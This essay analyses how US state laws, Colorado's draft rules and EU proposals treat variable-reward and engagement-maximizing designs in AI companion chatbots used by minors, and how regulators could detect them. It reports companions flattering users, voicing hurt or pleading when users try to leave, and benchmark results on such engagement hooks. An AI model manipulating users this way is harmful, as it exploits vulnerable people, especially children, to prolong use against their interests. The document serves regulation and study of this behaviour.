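Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving a minor "a system of rewards or affirmations", whether "on a variable schedule or otherwise". This applies only to systems meant to reinforce behaviour or maximize the time the minor spends with the companion.

The words "or otherwise" in the Oregon law make the reward schedule irrelevant. The law covers a compliment after every message as well as one after every tenth message on average, provided the purpose is the same. Because it mentions variable rewards but doesn't require them, no one has to prove that a pattern was unpredictable.

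The word "affirmations" answers the question that "similar rewards" leaves open in Idaho and Iowa. It also creates a problem, because affirmations can reinforce good behaviour. If a teenager asks a companion to congratulate them after every run, this is arguably a system of affirmations with the purpose of reinforcing behaviour, and a literal reading would prohibit it even if the teenager used the app for only two minutes a day. A court might avoid that result by reading "behavior" to mean use of the companion, but the statute doesn't limit the word that way.

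The word "system" may also narrow the definition. Random variation in the warmth of a model's replies probably isn't a system of affirmations. A model selected over many rounds for how long it keeps teenagers talking would be more likely to qualify.

Oregon also restricts how a companion can respond when a minor wants to leave, use it less or delete the account. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this would cover the companion's plea that it exists only for the user. It probably wouldn't cover the hint that the companion has one more thing to say, because that arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. A regulator might instead apply the reward clause by treating the promised message as part of a system of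 rewards.

### A list of techniques

Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. These include excessive praise, building romantic bonds, and soliciting gifts or in-app purchases, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A regulator can look for these techniques in a conversation without working out when each reward arrived.

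It is hard to decide how much praise is excessive. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old an essay is good may be accurate, but one that calls every essay brilliant is flattering the student. A list of forbidden designs can also miss one that nobody thought to include. Random bonus points, the standard example of a variable reward, don't clearly fit under romantic bonding, praise or requests for money.

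### Four designs compared

This table applies the three approaches to a companion used by a minor. It assumes that the company wants to increase engagement and knows the user is a minor. The answers are interpretations, since no court has tested any of the provisions.

| Design | Idaho, Iowa and Colorado | Oregon | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random bonus points | Prohibited | Prohibited | Doubtful, unless tied to a restricted technique |
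| Fixed reward for seven daily visits in a row | Probably allowed, because the user knows when it will come | Prohibited | Doubtful, unless tied to a restricted technique |
| Unpredictable affection | Probably outside the reward clause | Prohibited if it amounts to a system of affirmations | Restricted if it involves excessive praise or romantic bonding |
| Constant praise | Outside the reward clause | Prohibited if it amounts to a system of affirmations | Restricted if excessive |

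Only the first approach depends on unpredictability, and it may cover only the first design. It fits Linky's random card draws much better than a companion's conversation. It would not address constant praise, the clearest result of training on user approval.

The affectionate designs may still violate other provisions of the same laws. Idaho and Iowa require reasonable measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence and could lead a reasonable person to think they are talking to a human. That requirement might cover "I've been so lonely without you," however often the companion writes it, but probably not "You're the funniest person I know."

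### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado has explained its reward clause in more detail than the other states have. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law, which the state attorney general heads, proposed its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Rule 11.2 lets the department consider whether a reward increases or sustains a minor's session length, return frequency or time on the platform "through variable reinforcement".

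The same rule gives examples of "points or similar rewards", including badges, leaderboards, login streaks, prize wheels and extra features unlocked by time spent or frequent visits. Some of these are random, but a login streak is usually predictable.

The best way to reconcile the two parts is to read the list as defining what counts as a reward, with the statute forbidding those rewards only when they arrive at unpredictable intervals. On this reading, a fixed seven-day streak remains legal, but adding a surprise bonus on a random day would make it illegal. Relationship levels with published requirements would also be legal, but Paradot's unexplained promotion might not be.

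A company could reasonably worry that the department will read the list more broadly. The draft gives worked examples for other rules but none of a permitted streak. The department could solve the problem by adding a sentence that says fixed, disclosed rewards are allowed, if that is what it means. To prohibit streaks, it would need a better basis than a statute limited to unpredictable rewards.

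Rule 8.2 addresses training but doesn't prohibit any training method. Some of the Colorado act's exclusions depend on whether a service is designed to simulate emotional companionship. To decide this, the department would consider factors including whether the company's training and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". Other factors include memory of past conversations and the option to give a chatbot a name or a fictional backstory.

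Suppose a company claims one of these exclusions for a study helper. If the company trained the model heavily on thumbs-up ratings, noticed that the model had begun to flatter users and didn't fix it, the department could count this against the claim. The words "failed to address" mean the company needn't have intended the flattery. But losing the exclusion would only bring the helper under the act, and the department would still have to show a separate violation, such as awarding points at random or simulating emotional dependence.

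A related factor is whether a service creates "reinforcement loops that encourage users to return for reassurance". This resembles the concern about variable rewards, but it too helps determine which products the law covers. Colorado's draft therefore uses affection and training to define the product, and points to define the forbidden reward.

The rules may have changed since August. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* promised a revised draft by September 23, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing for October 26. As of early December, there was no sign that the department had adopted final rules. The draft rules and the act share a start date of January 1, 2027, and the act takes effect then even if the rules aren't final.

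### Intent

Idaho, Iowa and Colorado require an intent to encourage increased engagement, and Oregon requires a purpose. A company could say that it gives out random badges to celebrate users' progress, not to keep them online. But the intent would be hard to deny if internal documents showed that the company tested the badges, found that they raised return visits and kept them for that reason.

Colorado's draft rule would let the department use a reward's effect as evidence. That is closer to the British gambling standard, whose test is whether a feature could reasonably be expected to encourage harmful play. But a reward can have an effect its designer didn't intend. A badge meant only to mark finished lessons might bring children back because they enjoy collecting things.

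Training complicates the question of intent. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to get return visits, and the model learns to hand out bonus points at irregular times, a schedule nobody designed. The intent required by Idaho's clause concerns engagement, not unpredictability, so a company that chose return visits as its training target arguably had that intent, even if it didn't expect the irregular timing.

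Oregon's wording also suits learned behaviour fairly well, because it requires the operator to prevent the companion from delivering the rewards. A company couldn't avoid liability just by showing that no employee wrote the reward schedule. It might still argue that a pattern nobody planned has no purpose, but the counterargument would be that the training target supplied the purpose.

### Knowing that a user is a minor

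A ban that protects only minors depends on what the company knows about its users. California's 2025 law imposes its duties towards minors only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports criticism that companies can easily claim not to know. The Tech Oversight Project raised the same concern when it withdrew its support.

Idaho and Iowa also cover cases where the operator is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Oregon requires only that the operator "knows or has reason to believe" this. If a user gave an adult's birth date when signing up but often mentions ninth-grade homework, the operator probably has reason to believe the user is a minor. It might still argue that it isn't reasonably certain, since a parent or teacher could also mention such homework.

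Colorado requires more of companies, which must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages. Under draft Rule 9.2, they couldn't rely only on what users say about their age, and an inconclusive result wouldn't justify treating someone as an adult. Ignoring repeated references to grade-level schoolwork could count as willfully disregarding evidence that the user is a minor. The rule also limits the data companies can collect and keep for this purpose, though checking conversations for signs of age still requires some monitoring.

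Small differences in wording may also affect which children are protected. Idaho's clause applies when the account holder is a minor, so it might not protect a child who uses a parent's account. Iowa's refers to a "minor user", and Colorado's covers both minor account holders and minor users.

### Excluded products

Oregon has the broadest reward clause of the five but applies it to a fairly narrow group of products. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A general-purpose chatbot that only answers questions might not qualify, even if some people treat it as a friend.

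Iowa's reward clause forbids fewer rewards than Oregon's, but it is more likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot. It applies to any publicly accessible AI whose primary purpose is to simulate human conversation, with several exclusions.

One of Iowa's exclusions could matter for large platforms because it exempts a feature within another application "that does not have the primary purpose of simulating human conversation". If those words describe the larger application, Meta could argue that its character chatbots on Instagram are exempt, because Instagram is mainly for sharing photos and videos. If they describe the feature, the chatbots are covered. According to Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), Georgia's bill had no such exclusion and so clearly covered companies like Meta and Google.

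Agents mostly fall outside these laws. Oregon excludes software used solely for purposes such as productivity, education or technical assistance. Colorado excludes services designed and marketed primarily for business use. Iowa has no general exclusion for productivity tools, but a coding agent's primary purpose is to write and run code, not to simulate conversation. The three reward clauses would not protect a teenager who compulsively prompts such an agent.

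Oregon and Colorado also exclude video game characters that discuss only the game, which leaves loot boxes in ordinary games to other laws. Colorado's draft makes it harder for a company to exempt a companion app by calling it a game, because the department would consider whether the chatbot is the game's primary or only component. So Linky's mini-games wouldn't be enough to exempt its companions.

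### Enforcement and start dates

The laws in Hawaii, New York and California were in effect by September 2026. Tobey and colleagues list the other nine as starting in 2027. Colorado's begins on January 1, and Idaho's and Iowa's begin on July 1.

In Iowa, only the attorney general can enforce the law. An operator can face an injunction and must pay the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. If each random bonus to each child counts as a violation, giving ten bonuses to each of 50 children would reach the cap, which may be less than the feature earns a large company.

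Oregon lets individuals sue. A successful plaintiff can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and the court can award attorney fees. The law sets no overall cap, so the same feature could cost a company with many young users far more in Oregon than in Iowa. But the plaintiff must show a loss of money or property or some other injury in fact. A child who bought extra currency to continue a reward streak would have an easier case than one who stayed up late, and both would need evidence that the reward caused what they did.

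As introduced, Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) made a violation a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general would enforce the bill, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. *Ga. Law Expands Safeguards For Chatbot Users* (Riggall, 2026) reports that Georgia's law doesn't allow private lawsuits.

### Parental controls and the federal bills

ITIF generally opposes chatbot regulation, but it objects less strongly to bans on rewards. In 2025, it called rules on virtual rewards more reasonable than vague duties or bans on minors' access. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that random tokens, loot boxes and daily login requirements can manipulate children. But it considers parental controls "an even better approach" than Colorado's ban, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to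 another. For example, an educational companion might celebrate a good test result, while another might act sad when a child misses a day.

The test-result example is a better objection to Oregon's wording than to Colorado's. Colorado's clause doesn't cover a celebration after every A, because the celebration is predictable and its purpose may be to encourage studying rather than more time with the chatbot. Oregon's clause covers rewards that reinforce any kind of behaviour, although its exclusion for purely educational software might protect the product.

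Parental controls can also cover predictable rewards, which Colorado's clause misses. A parent could switch off a login streak that keeps a child awake without showing that it was random. But the controls only work if parents know about the feature and turn it off. Padilla argued for SB 243 on the grounds that children are especially vulnerable to addictive chatbots, but children whose parents never open the settings would get no protection. Turning such rewards off by default would solve much of this problem and still let families choose.

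The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, follows ITIF's preferred approach. It would let parents disable rewards and push notifications, set time limits and adjust privacy settings. Parents would decide whether to allow a random bonus or a fixed streak, so nobody would have to classify the reward schedule.

Other federal bills would affect rewards less directly. The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June 2026, would require online services to ensure that their design features prevent and mitigate harm to minors. That duty could cover a variable reward if it caused harm, but ITIF warns that such duties are vague and could lead companies to restrict useful content. The GUARD Act would keep minors off AI companions altogether, so a reward rule would add little protection on those products. The CHAT Act 2.0, introduced in July, would sort chatbots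 into tiers, which could avoid treating companions and customer service tools alike. Any of these bills that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

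## How could a regulator detect a variable-reward structure in a chatbot?

A regulator can check a slot game's reward schedule against its written design, but a chatbot has no written schedule for showing affection, so the regulator would have to estimate one from its replies. Irregular affection would be weak evidence of a harmful design, because ordinary conversation is irregular too. Affection that increases when a user is about to leave would be much stronger evidence.

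### What gambling laboratories test

In Britain, an independent laboratory has to examine an online casino game before its release. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) assigns this work to "test houses" that the Commission has approved. According to the Commission, they review the random number generator's source code, run statistical tests on its output and check the game's mathematics. They also use software to play the game a very large number of times and check whether its return to player, the share of stakes it pays back, matches the design.

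*GLI-19* (2026), a draft standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), requires each draw to be independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help anyone predict the next. Laboratories can check this with runs tests, which look for unusual streaks, and serial correlation tests, which look for links between successive results.

Operators must also monitor games after release, and how much error they can tolerate depends on how rare the prizes are. After 10,000 plays, a £1 game that pays £1.90 half the time will usually have returned between 93% and 97% of the money staked. One that pays £950 on one play in 1,000 has the same long-run average but could have returned from about 35% to 155% by luck alone. A chatbot's rare rewards would be hard to measure for the same reason.

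These laboratories mainly check fairness. The 2021 strategy lets operators test their own compliance with the rules on autoplay and on products that exploit or encourage problem gambling. So even in gambling, outside experts verify that the rewards are random but don't necessarily check whether the design is harmful.

A laboratory could test some chatbot features in much the same way. The odds in Linky's card draws are presumably set in its software, as they would be for the random bonus points that Idaho, Iowa and Colorado prohibit. A chatbot's expressions of affection are harder to test because they depend on the model, the user's messages and the chatbot's memory.

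### Estimating the schedule

A regulator could estimate the schedule in four steps:

1. Define the user reward before looking at the data, for example as a reply that most raters score at least 4 out of 5 for affection. Some users should rate replies too, to check that they value what the raters count.
2. Label every reply in a sample of logs or simulated conversations, keeping each user's replies in order.
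3. Count the replies from each reward to the next. These counts are the gaps.
4. Compare the gaps with those of a random schedule, and test whether rewards depend on what the user has just done, especially on signs of leaving.

If each reply has the same probability p of being a reward, regardless of earlier replies, the gaps have a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

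standard deviation / mean = √(1 − p).

If each reply independently has a probability p = 0.2 of carrying a reward, the mean gap between rewards is 5 replies and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 0.89. A fixed schedule has a ratio of 0 because every gap is the same. The ratio for a random schedule falls as rewards become more common, to 0.45 at p = 0.8, so a regulator should compare the measured ratio with √(1 − p) rather than a single cut-off.

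Even a close match wouldn't prove that the user found the rewards unpredictable. All four patterns in this table reward one reply in five on average.

| Pattern of rewards | Ratio | Could the user predict them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every fifth reply | 0 | Yes |
| Gaps that alternate between 1 and 9 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Each reply at random | 0.89 | No |
| Praise for every correct answer, from a student who gets a random fifth right | 0.89 | Yes, if the student knows which answers are right |

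A serial correlation test would identify rewards that come at alternating short and long gaps, because a short gap always follows a long one. It wouldn't help with a tutoring chatbot that praises every correct answer from a student whose correct answers come at random. This is continuous reinforcement of good work, but a regulator who counted praise per message would see a pattern like a slot machine's payouts.

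Rewards often come at irregular intervals in ordinary conversation too. A friend may offer comfort only when someone is upset, which doesn't happen on a schedule. A regulator would therefore need to check whether the user's own messages explain when the chatbot gives rewards. Colorado's draft rules refer to "variable reinforcement", but irregular gaps between rewards would be poor proof of it on their own.

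### Rewards that depend on leaving

Suppose a chatbot replies affectionately to 60% of messages in which the user seems about to leave and to 20% of all other messages. The first rate is three times the second, so the chatbot's affection depends on whether the user seems about to leave.

The gaps between affectionate replies would hardly reveal whether a companion chatbot is more affectionate when users signal that they are leaving. Suppose 5% of messages, scattered at random, are leaving signals, and the chatbot replies affectionately to 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The overall rate of affection is then 22% (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2). The ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean would be 0.88, almost the same as for a chatbot that ignored the signals. A regulator therefore has to test separately whether affection depends on leaving signals.

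Britain's ban on adaptive games, in the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7*, is a close parallel because it stops a slot game from improving the odds for a player who is about to quit. The GLI draft also has a rule, like Britain's, against encouraging players to continue when they want to stop.

The test needs enough goodbyes to give a precise result. With 1,000 other messages, the 40-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points if there were 100 leaving signals, and about 30 points if there were 10. Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, so a regulator might need 430 to 830 conversations to collect 100 goodbyes. It could also count shorter messages or longer pauses as leaving signals, but these are more ambiguous.

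A high ratio can also have an innocent explanation, since people tend to be warm when they part. "Sleep well, I enjoyed our chat" is affectionate and lets the user go. Raters should therefore label separately whether a reply accepts the goodbye or tries to delay it. The AI Accountability Lab reports that when its auditors said they would stop using the app, companions often expressed hurt or confusion and asked them to justify leaving. These replies are much more worrying than an affectionate goodbye.

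A controlled test would show whether a user's goodbye itself changes the chatbot's replies. The regulator could copy a real or simulated conversation, end one copy with a goodbye and the other with a neutral message, and generate many replies to each. Since the copies differ only in the last message, the test would rule out other explanations, such as people saying goodbye more often after emotional late-night conversations.

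### Benchmarks for engagement-seeking behaviour

Researchers already label chatbot replies on a large scale in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. An early example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. Across the 14 models tested, all now outdated, 77% of replies to the prompts on user retention were labelled as attempts to foster a sense of friendship. Rumage (2025) reports that on another benchmark, HumaneBench, most chatbots were safe by default but easy to steer into manipulative replies.

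Results for newer models vary widely. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. A third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from real conversations. The study checked the replies for nine undesirable behaviours, including flattery, claims to have emotions and "engagement hooks". A hook is any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for.

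Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6-Astra 19.2% and Claude-Opus-5.5 28.6%, while DeepSeek and Qwen models failed around 60%. In conversations of two to five turns, where each check covered several replies, the rates rose to 20.1% for Grok-4.7 and 24.0% for GPT-6-Astra. These figures combine all nine behaviours, so they don't measure how often the models used engagement hooks. They also overstate how often the behaviours occur in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had provoked these behaviours in older models.

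*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in simulated conversations of up to six turns. Only 1.7% of conversations were free of messages that might solicit further interaction, though this criterion is broad enough that "Let me know how it goes" might fail. Across 12 harmful behaviours linked to emotional dependence, the models avoided the behaviour in 35% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 59.7%.

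*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more attached. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 played users who began with ordinary requests and then, over as many as 12 exchanges, treated the chatbot as increasingly human, close or indispensable. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 separately scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. The test covered eight models that were available free in April 2026. In Claude Sonnet 4's scoring, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average (0.14) and an older Grok model had the highest (0.99).

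Grok did worst in one benchmark and best in another. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, and the Grok models also changed quickly. Huang and colleagues found that the failure rate fell from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 in 19 months. A regulator would therefore have to test the version people are using now.

None of these benchmarks estimates a reward schedule. They measure how often a behaviour occurs or how strong it is, but not whether a user could predict it. Singh and colleagues scored every reply in order and published their 800 transcripts, so other researchers could measure the gaps between rewards, but the conversations are short for that purpose. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of containing a reward, 27% of 12-reply conversations and 66% of six-reply conversations would contain fewer than two rewards and therefore no complete gap.

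### Raters and simulated users

People often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative or harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had several outside experts judge the same conversations on four measures from HumaneBench. Two experts gave the same answer 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. Automated judging can also be inconsistent. When one language model judged 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same answer every time for only 82.5% of them.

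A regulator that relied on a single automated judge could accuse or clear a company because of how that judge uses the scoring scale. In the study by Singh and colleagues, two judges ranked the eight models almost identically but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between users who became attached in a particular way and users who didn't. One judge gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%.

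Labelling errors can also distort both calculations. Suppose a rater misses 20% of affectionate replies and wrongly labels 10% of the others as affectionate. True rates of 60% and 20% would appear as 52% and 24%, and the ratio between them would fall from 3 to about 2.2. For a fixed schedule, missing a random 20% of rewards would raise the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 0 to 0.45. A regulator should therefore measure its raters' error rates first. It should also hide the user's message from raters where possible, since someone who has just read a goodbye may see clinginess in a neutral reply.

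Simulated users make large tests affordable, but the test's designers decide when those users leave. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that Claude-Opus-4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with an offer, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest model. It also had the most simulated users who left satisfied and the most who gave up, though *UXBench Pro* cautions that this may partly reflect the rules that tell simulated users when to stop.

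A test can also treat leaving as a failure. *EmoHarbor* (2026), which evaluates emotional support, penalizes the chatbot when the simulated user leaves early. That may be reasonable when a distressed person leaves because the chatbot isn't helping, but it is the wrong measure for finding chatbots that make leaving difficult.

Simulation can't show which replies a real person would value, so it is better suited to the controlled goodbye test, where the researcher inserts the goodbye message and records only the chatbot's response.

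### Personalization and access to logs

Combining data across users can make regular schedules look variable. Suppose one person gets an affectionate reply to every second message and another to every tenth. Both schedules are perfectly regular, but combining an equal number of gaps from each person gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, for a ratio of 0.67. A regulator should therefore calculate the ratio for each user before combining results. The Gambling Commission similarly bars operators from combining game-monitoring data so broadly that they hide an error in, say, the mobile version.

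A regulator can also easily miss behaviour that affects only a small group of users. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful advice to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If a companion treated 2% of its users differently, a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Tests with new accounts might miss the behaviour too, because the chatbot would have no history from which to recognise a vulnerable user.

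Outside testers often can't tell what they are testing. The AI Accountability Lab found that the five companion apps it audited don't disclose which or how many language models they use. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so their results describe the models more than the finished products.

Part 5 of the *Gambling Act 2005* lets Britain's Gambling Commission require an online operator to submit to a test. A chatbot regulator with a similar power could ask for conversation logs, along with the model version and any A/B test group for each reply.

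Those logs would contain some of the most private things people write. To limit the intrusion, the company could run the regulator's labelling software on its own servers and hand over only the gaps and counts for each user, without names. An independent auditor would still need to read a sample, with users' consent, to check that the labels were accurate and that the company hadn't left out unfavourable conversations.

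The regulator would also have to decide when to repeat the test. In Britain, a change to a game's random number generator or rules requires a new laboratory test, but a change to the colour of a character's hat doesn't. Chatbot updates can't be divided so clearly, because one meant only to adjust tone could also change when and how often the chatbot is affectionate. Regular checks of live conversations would therefore be more useful than a single certificate before release.

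## Is gambling law the right model, or do other laws fit better?

Gambling law is a good model for random rewards that a company adds to a chatbot, such as card draws and surprise bonuses, but a poor one for the conversation itself, where the main worries are constant praise, emotional dependence and replies that make it hard to leave. Two European proposals from autumn 2026 address those worries more directly, but neither is law yet. American product liability can apply to almost any design, but only after someone is harmed and can prove the cause.

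### Reasons to borrow from gambling law

Psychologists have studied intermittent rewards since the 1930s, so a legislature that restricts them can name a specific pattern for inspectors to look for instead of relying on general unease about "addictive" technology. This approach works better for a companion app's paid card draws than for free chats, because most of the research on people involves money.

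A rule about reward schedules also does not regulate the opinions a chatbot expresses. A ban on random bonus points applies equally to a companion that discusses scripture and one that discusses football, whereas a rule against "harmful" conversation gives officials much more room to punish views they dislike.

Gambling law also has precedents for protecting particular groups. Countries that allow gambling generally set a minimum age, and the Genshin Impact settlement requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can buy a loot box. Britain requires online gambling companies to take part in a national self-exclusion scheme, which lets adults who know they have a problem block their own access to all of them at once. A similar scheme for companion apps could help someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app, without anyone having to classify the app's rewards.

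These precedents depend on licensing, though, and chatbot companies generally don't need a licence. A legislature that copies the wording of a gambling rule therefore doesn't get the testing and enforcement powers that come with licensing.

### Lost time

A slot machine player can lose their rent money, while someone sending free messages to an AI companion can't. This difference affects how much harm a rule could prevent, but it isn't a legal obstacle, because a design test doesn't require a stake.

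On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a broad consumer law that would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could then apply to a design that keeps people online without selling them anything. The Commission has also started to count lost time as harm. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their time.

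Lost time is harder to measure than lost money. Suppose someone means to chat for 20 minutes every night but stays for an hour. The extra time adds up to about 243 hours a year, which is a loss if they regret it but not if they are glad they stayed. The app's usage data look the same either way, so a regulator would need evidence of what people intended, such as failed attempts to cut down.

### Streaks and constant praise

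A test for unpredictability misses predictable streaks and constant praise, but legislatures can cover these separately, as Oregon did. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 of the DFA would also cover engagement streaks, along with autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and certain AI interactions.

Adding such rules solves the problem but weakens the case for the gambling model. If a law covers rewards on every schedule, random rewards are just one example of a suspicious design, and whether a design is legal has to depend on something other than unpredictability, such as the company's purpose or the effect on users.

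### Good teachers and friends

Unpredictable rewards are also common in healthy relationships. A piano teacher who says "that was beautiful" twice a year may inspire a pupil more than one who says it every week. Fraser and colleagues point out that companion chatbots often complement users' human relationships, and that users typically know they aren't talking to a person. A rule that treated every irregular compliment as a hazard would make these products duller without making them much safer.

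One way to distinguish the teacher from the slot machine is by what the reward depends on. The teacher's praise depends on how well the pupil plays, so the pupil can earn it by practising, while a slot player has no way to earn a jackpot through skill. An AI companion that becomes affectionate when someone tries to leave rewards them for staying, which benefits the company and may not benefit the user.

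The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act make a similar distinction. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines say the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people does not cover AI toys, games and learning apps that are generally beneficial. The distinction is sensible but laborious to apply to a chatbot, because somebody has to read the conversations to tell earned praise from praise meant to keep the user engaged, and raters often disagree.

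### Patterns that nobody planned

The intent that Idaho, Iowa and Colorado require could be difficult to prove if a reward pattern emerged from training. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, observe that a chatbot's humanlike qualities often arise without deliberate design, because the model has learned from human language, and that developers may not be able to control them fully. The timing of a chatbot's warmth could also arise without design and be hard to control fully.

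A law can use a different standard from gambling law's. Suppose a company updates an AI companion, and the new version turns out to compliment users at irregular intervals, which keeps some of them up all night.

| Standard | Example | Would the lack of a plan protect the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Idaho's reward clause | Possibly, unless its choice of training target shows the intent |
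| Foreseeability | DFA proposal | At first, but not once its own tests reveal the problem |
| Effect | EU AI Act | No, if the law's other conditions are met |

Foreseeability seems the fairest of these standards. An intent test rewards a company for keeping its motives out of its documents, while a test based only on effects could punish it for a few people's unusual reactions to a harmless feature. A company might avoid foreseeing a problem by not looking for one, but a law can prevent this by requiring companies to assess risks before release and monitor the product afterwards.

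### Adult choice

Some adults enjoy uncertainty and may want an aloof character who rarely compliments them. Modeling chatbot law on gambling law wouldn't rule this out, since gambling law mostly lets adults play and restricts how operators treat them. A chatbot law could do the same by letting adults turn risky features off.

According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the DFA would require services to let people disable features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or should reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Players of any age could also disable paid loot boxes.

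Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, fears that off switches will become as tiresome as cookie banners. The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes those who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most consumers want.

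Defaults matter because many people never change them. If only 10% of users ever change a setting, an off switch protects at most 10% of them, while turning the feature off by default would protect at least 90%. Adults who wanted the feature could still turn it on, so respect for adult choice doesn't by itself favour leaving it on by default.

A switch also suits some features better than others. It can easily disable streaks, card draws and notifications. It is less clear how a switch would work on affection that a model has learned to time well, because there is no separate feature to turn off. A company could offer a setting that makes the companion accept every goodbye, but it would have to train the model to follow that setting.

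### Free speech

In the United States, free-speech protection is probably the biggest legal obstacle to rules about a chatbot's conversation. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the state must show a compelling reason for the law and show that it restricts no more speech than necessary. Laws that don't depend on content generally face an easier test.

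Strict scrutiny is hard to satisfy, even for a law meant to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that the state's studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression. If a limit on chatbot praise faced the same test, a state would struggle to defend it, because there is very little evidence about variable rewards in free products.

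As a rough guide, the risk is higher if an official has to read what the chatbot wrote to apply the rule. An official can enforce a ban on random bonus points using only a record of when users received points. Enforcing Washington's rule on excessive praise means reading the praise and deciding whether it is too much, and Oregon's rule on affirmations has the same problem. A rule about when a companion is affectionate falls in between, because it targets a pattern but an official has to interpret the words to find it.

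Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that Character.AI's output was speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Even if later courts decide that a chatbot has no right to speak, its users could still claim a right to receive its output.

The free-speech objection is therefore a reason to prefer narrow, gambling-style rules over broad ones. A state that restricts only points, prizes and paid draws is much more likely to win in court, but its rules would not regulate the AI's conversations with users.

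### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including manipulative and deceptive techniques and the exploitation of a person's vulnerabilities. The Commission explained both prohibitions in guidelines it published on 4 February 2025.

The guidelines use unpredictable rewards as an example, but under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities rather than the ban on manipulation. The law firm Wiggin quotes the passage, which describes a game that uses AI to analyse children's behaviour and then creates "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules" to encourage excessive play. This is the closest EU guidance on AI comes to a variable-reward test.

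Even so, an unpredictable reward isn't enough to break the law. Under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, an authority would have to show that:

1. The AI system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
2. Its objective or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour.
3. The distortion caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

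The distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion". According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, an AI system probably stays within that limit if it operates transparently, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws.

A random card draw in a children's companion app might not meet these conditions. If every user has the same fixed 1% chance of a rare card, ordinary software can run the draw, and no AI system analyses or exploits the child. The draw would be much more likely to meet the conditions if an AI model raised a child's odds whenever that child seemed about to quit. Idaho's law, however, prohibits random points for minors even if the odds are the same for everyone.

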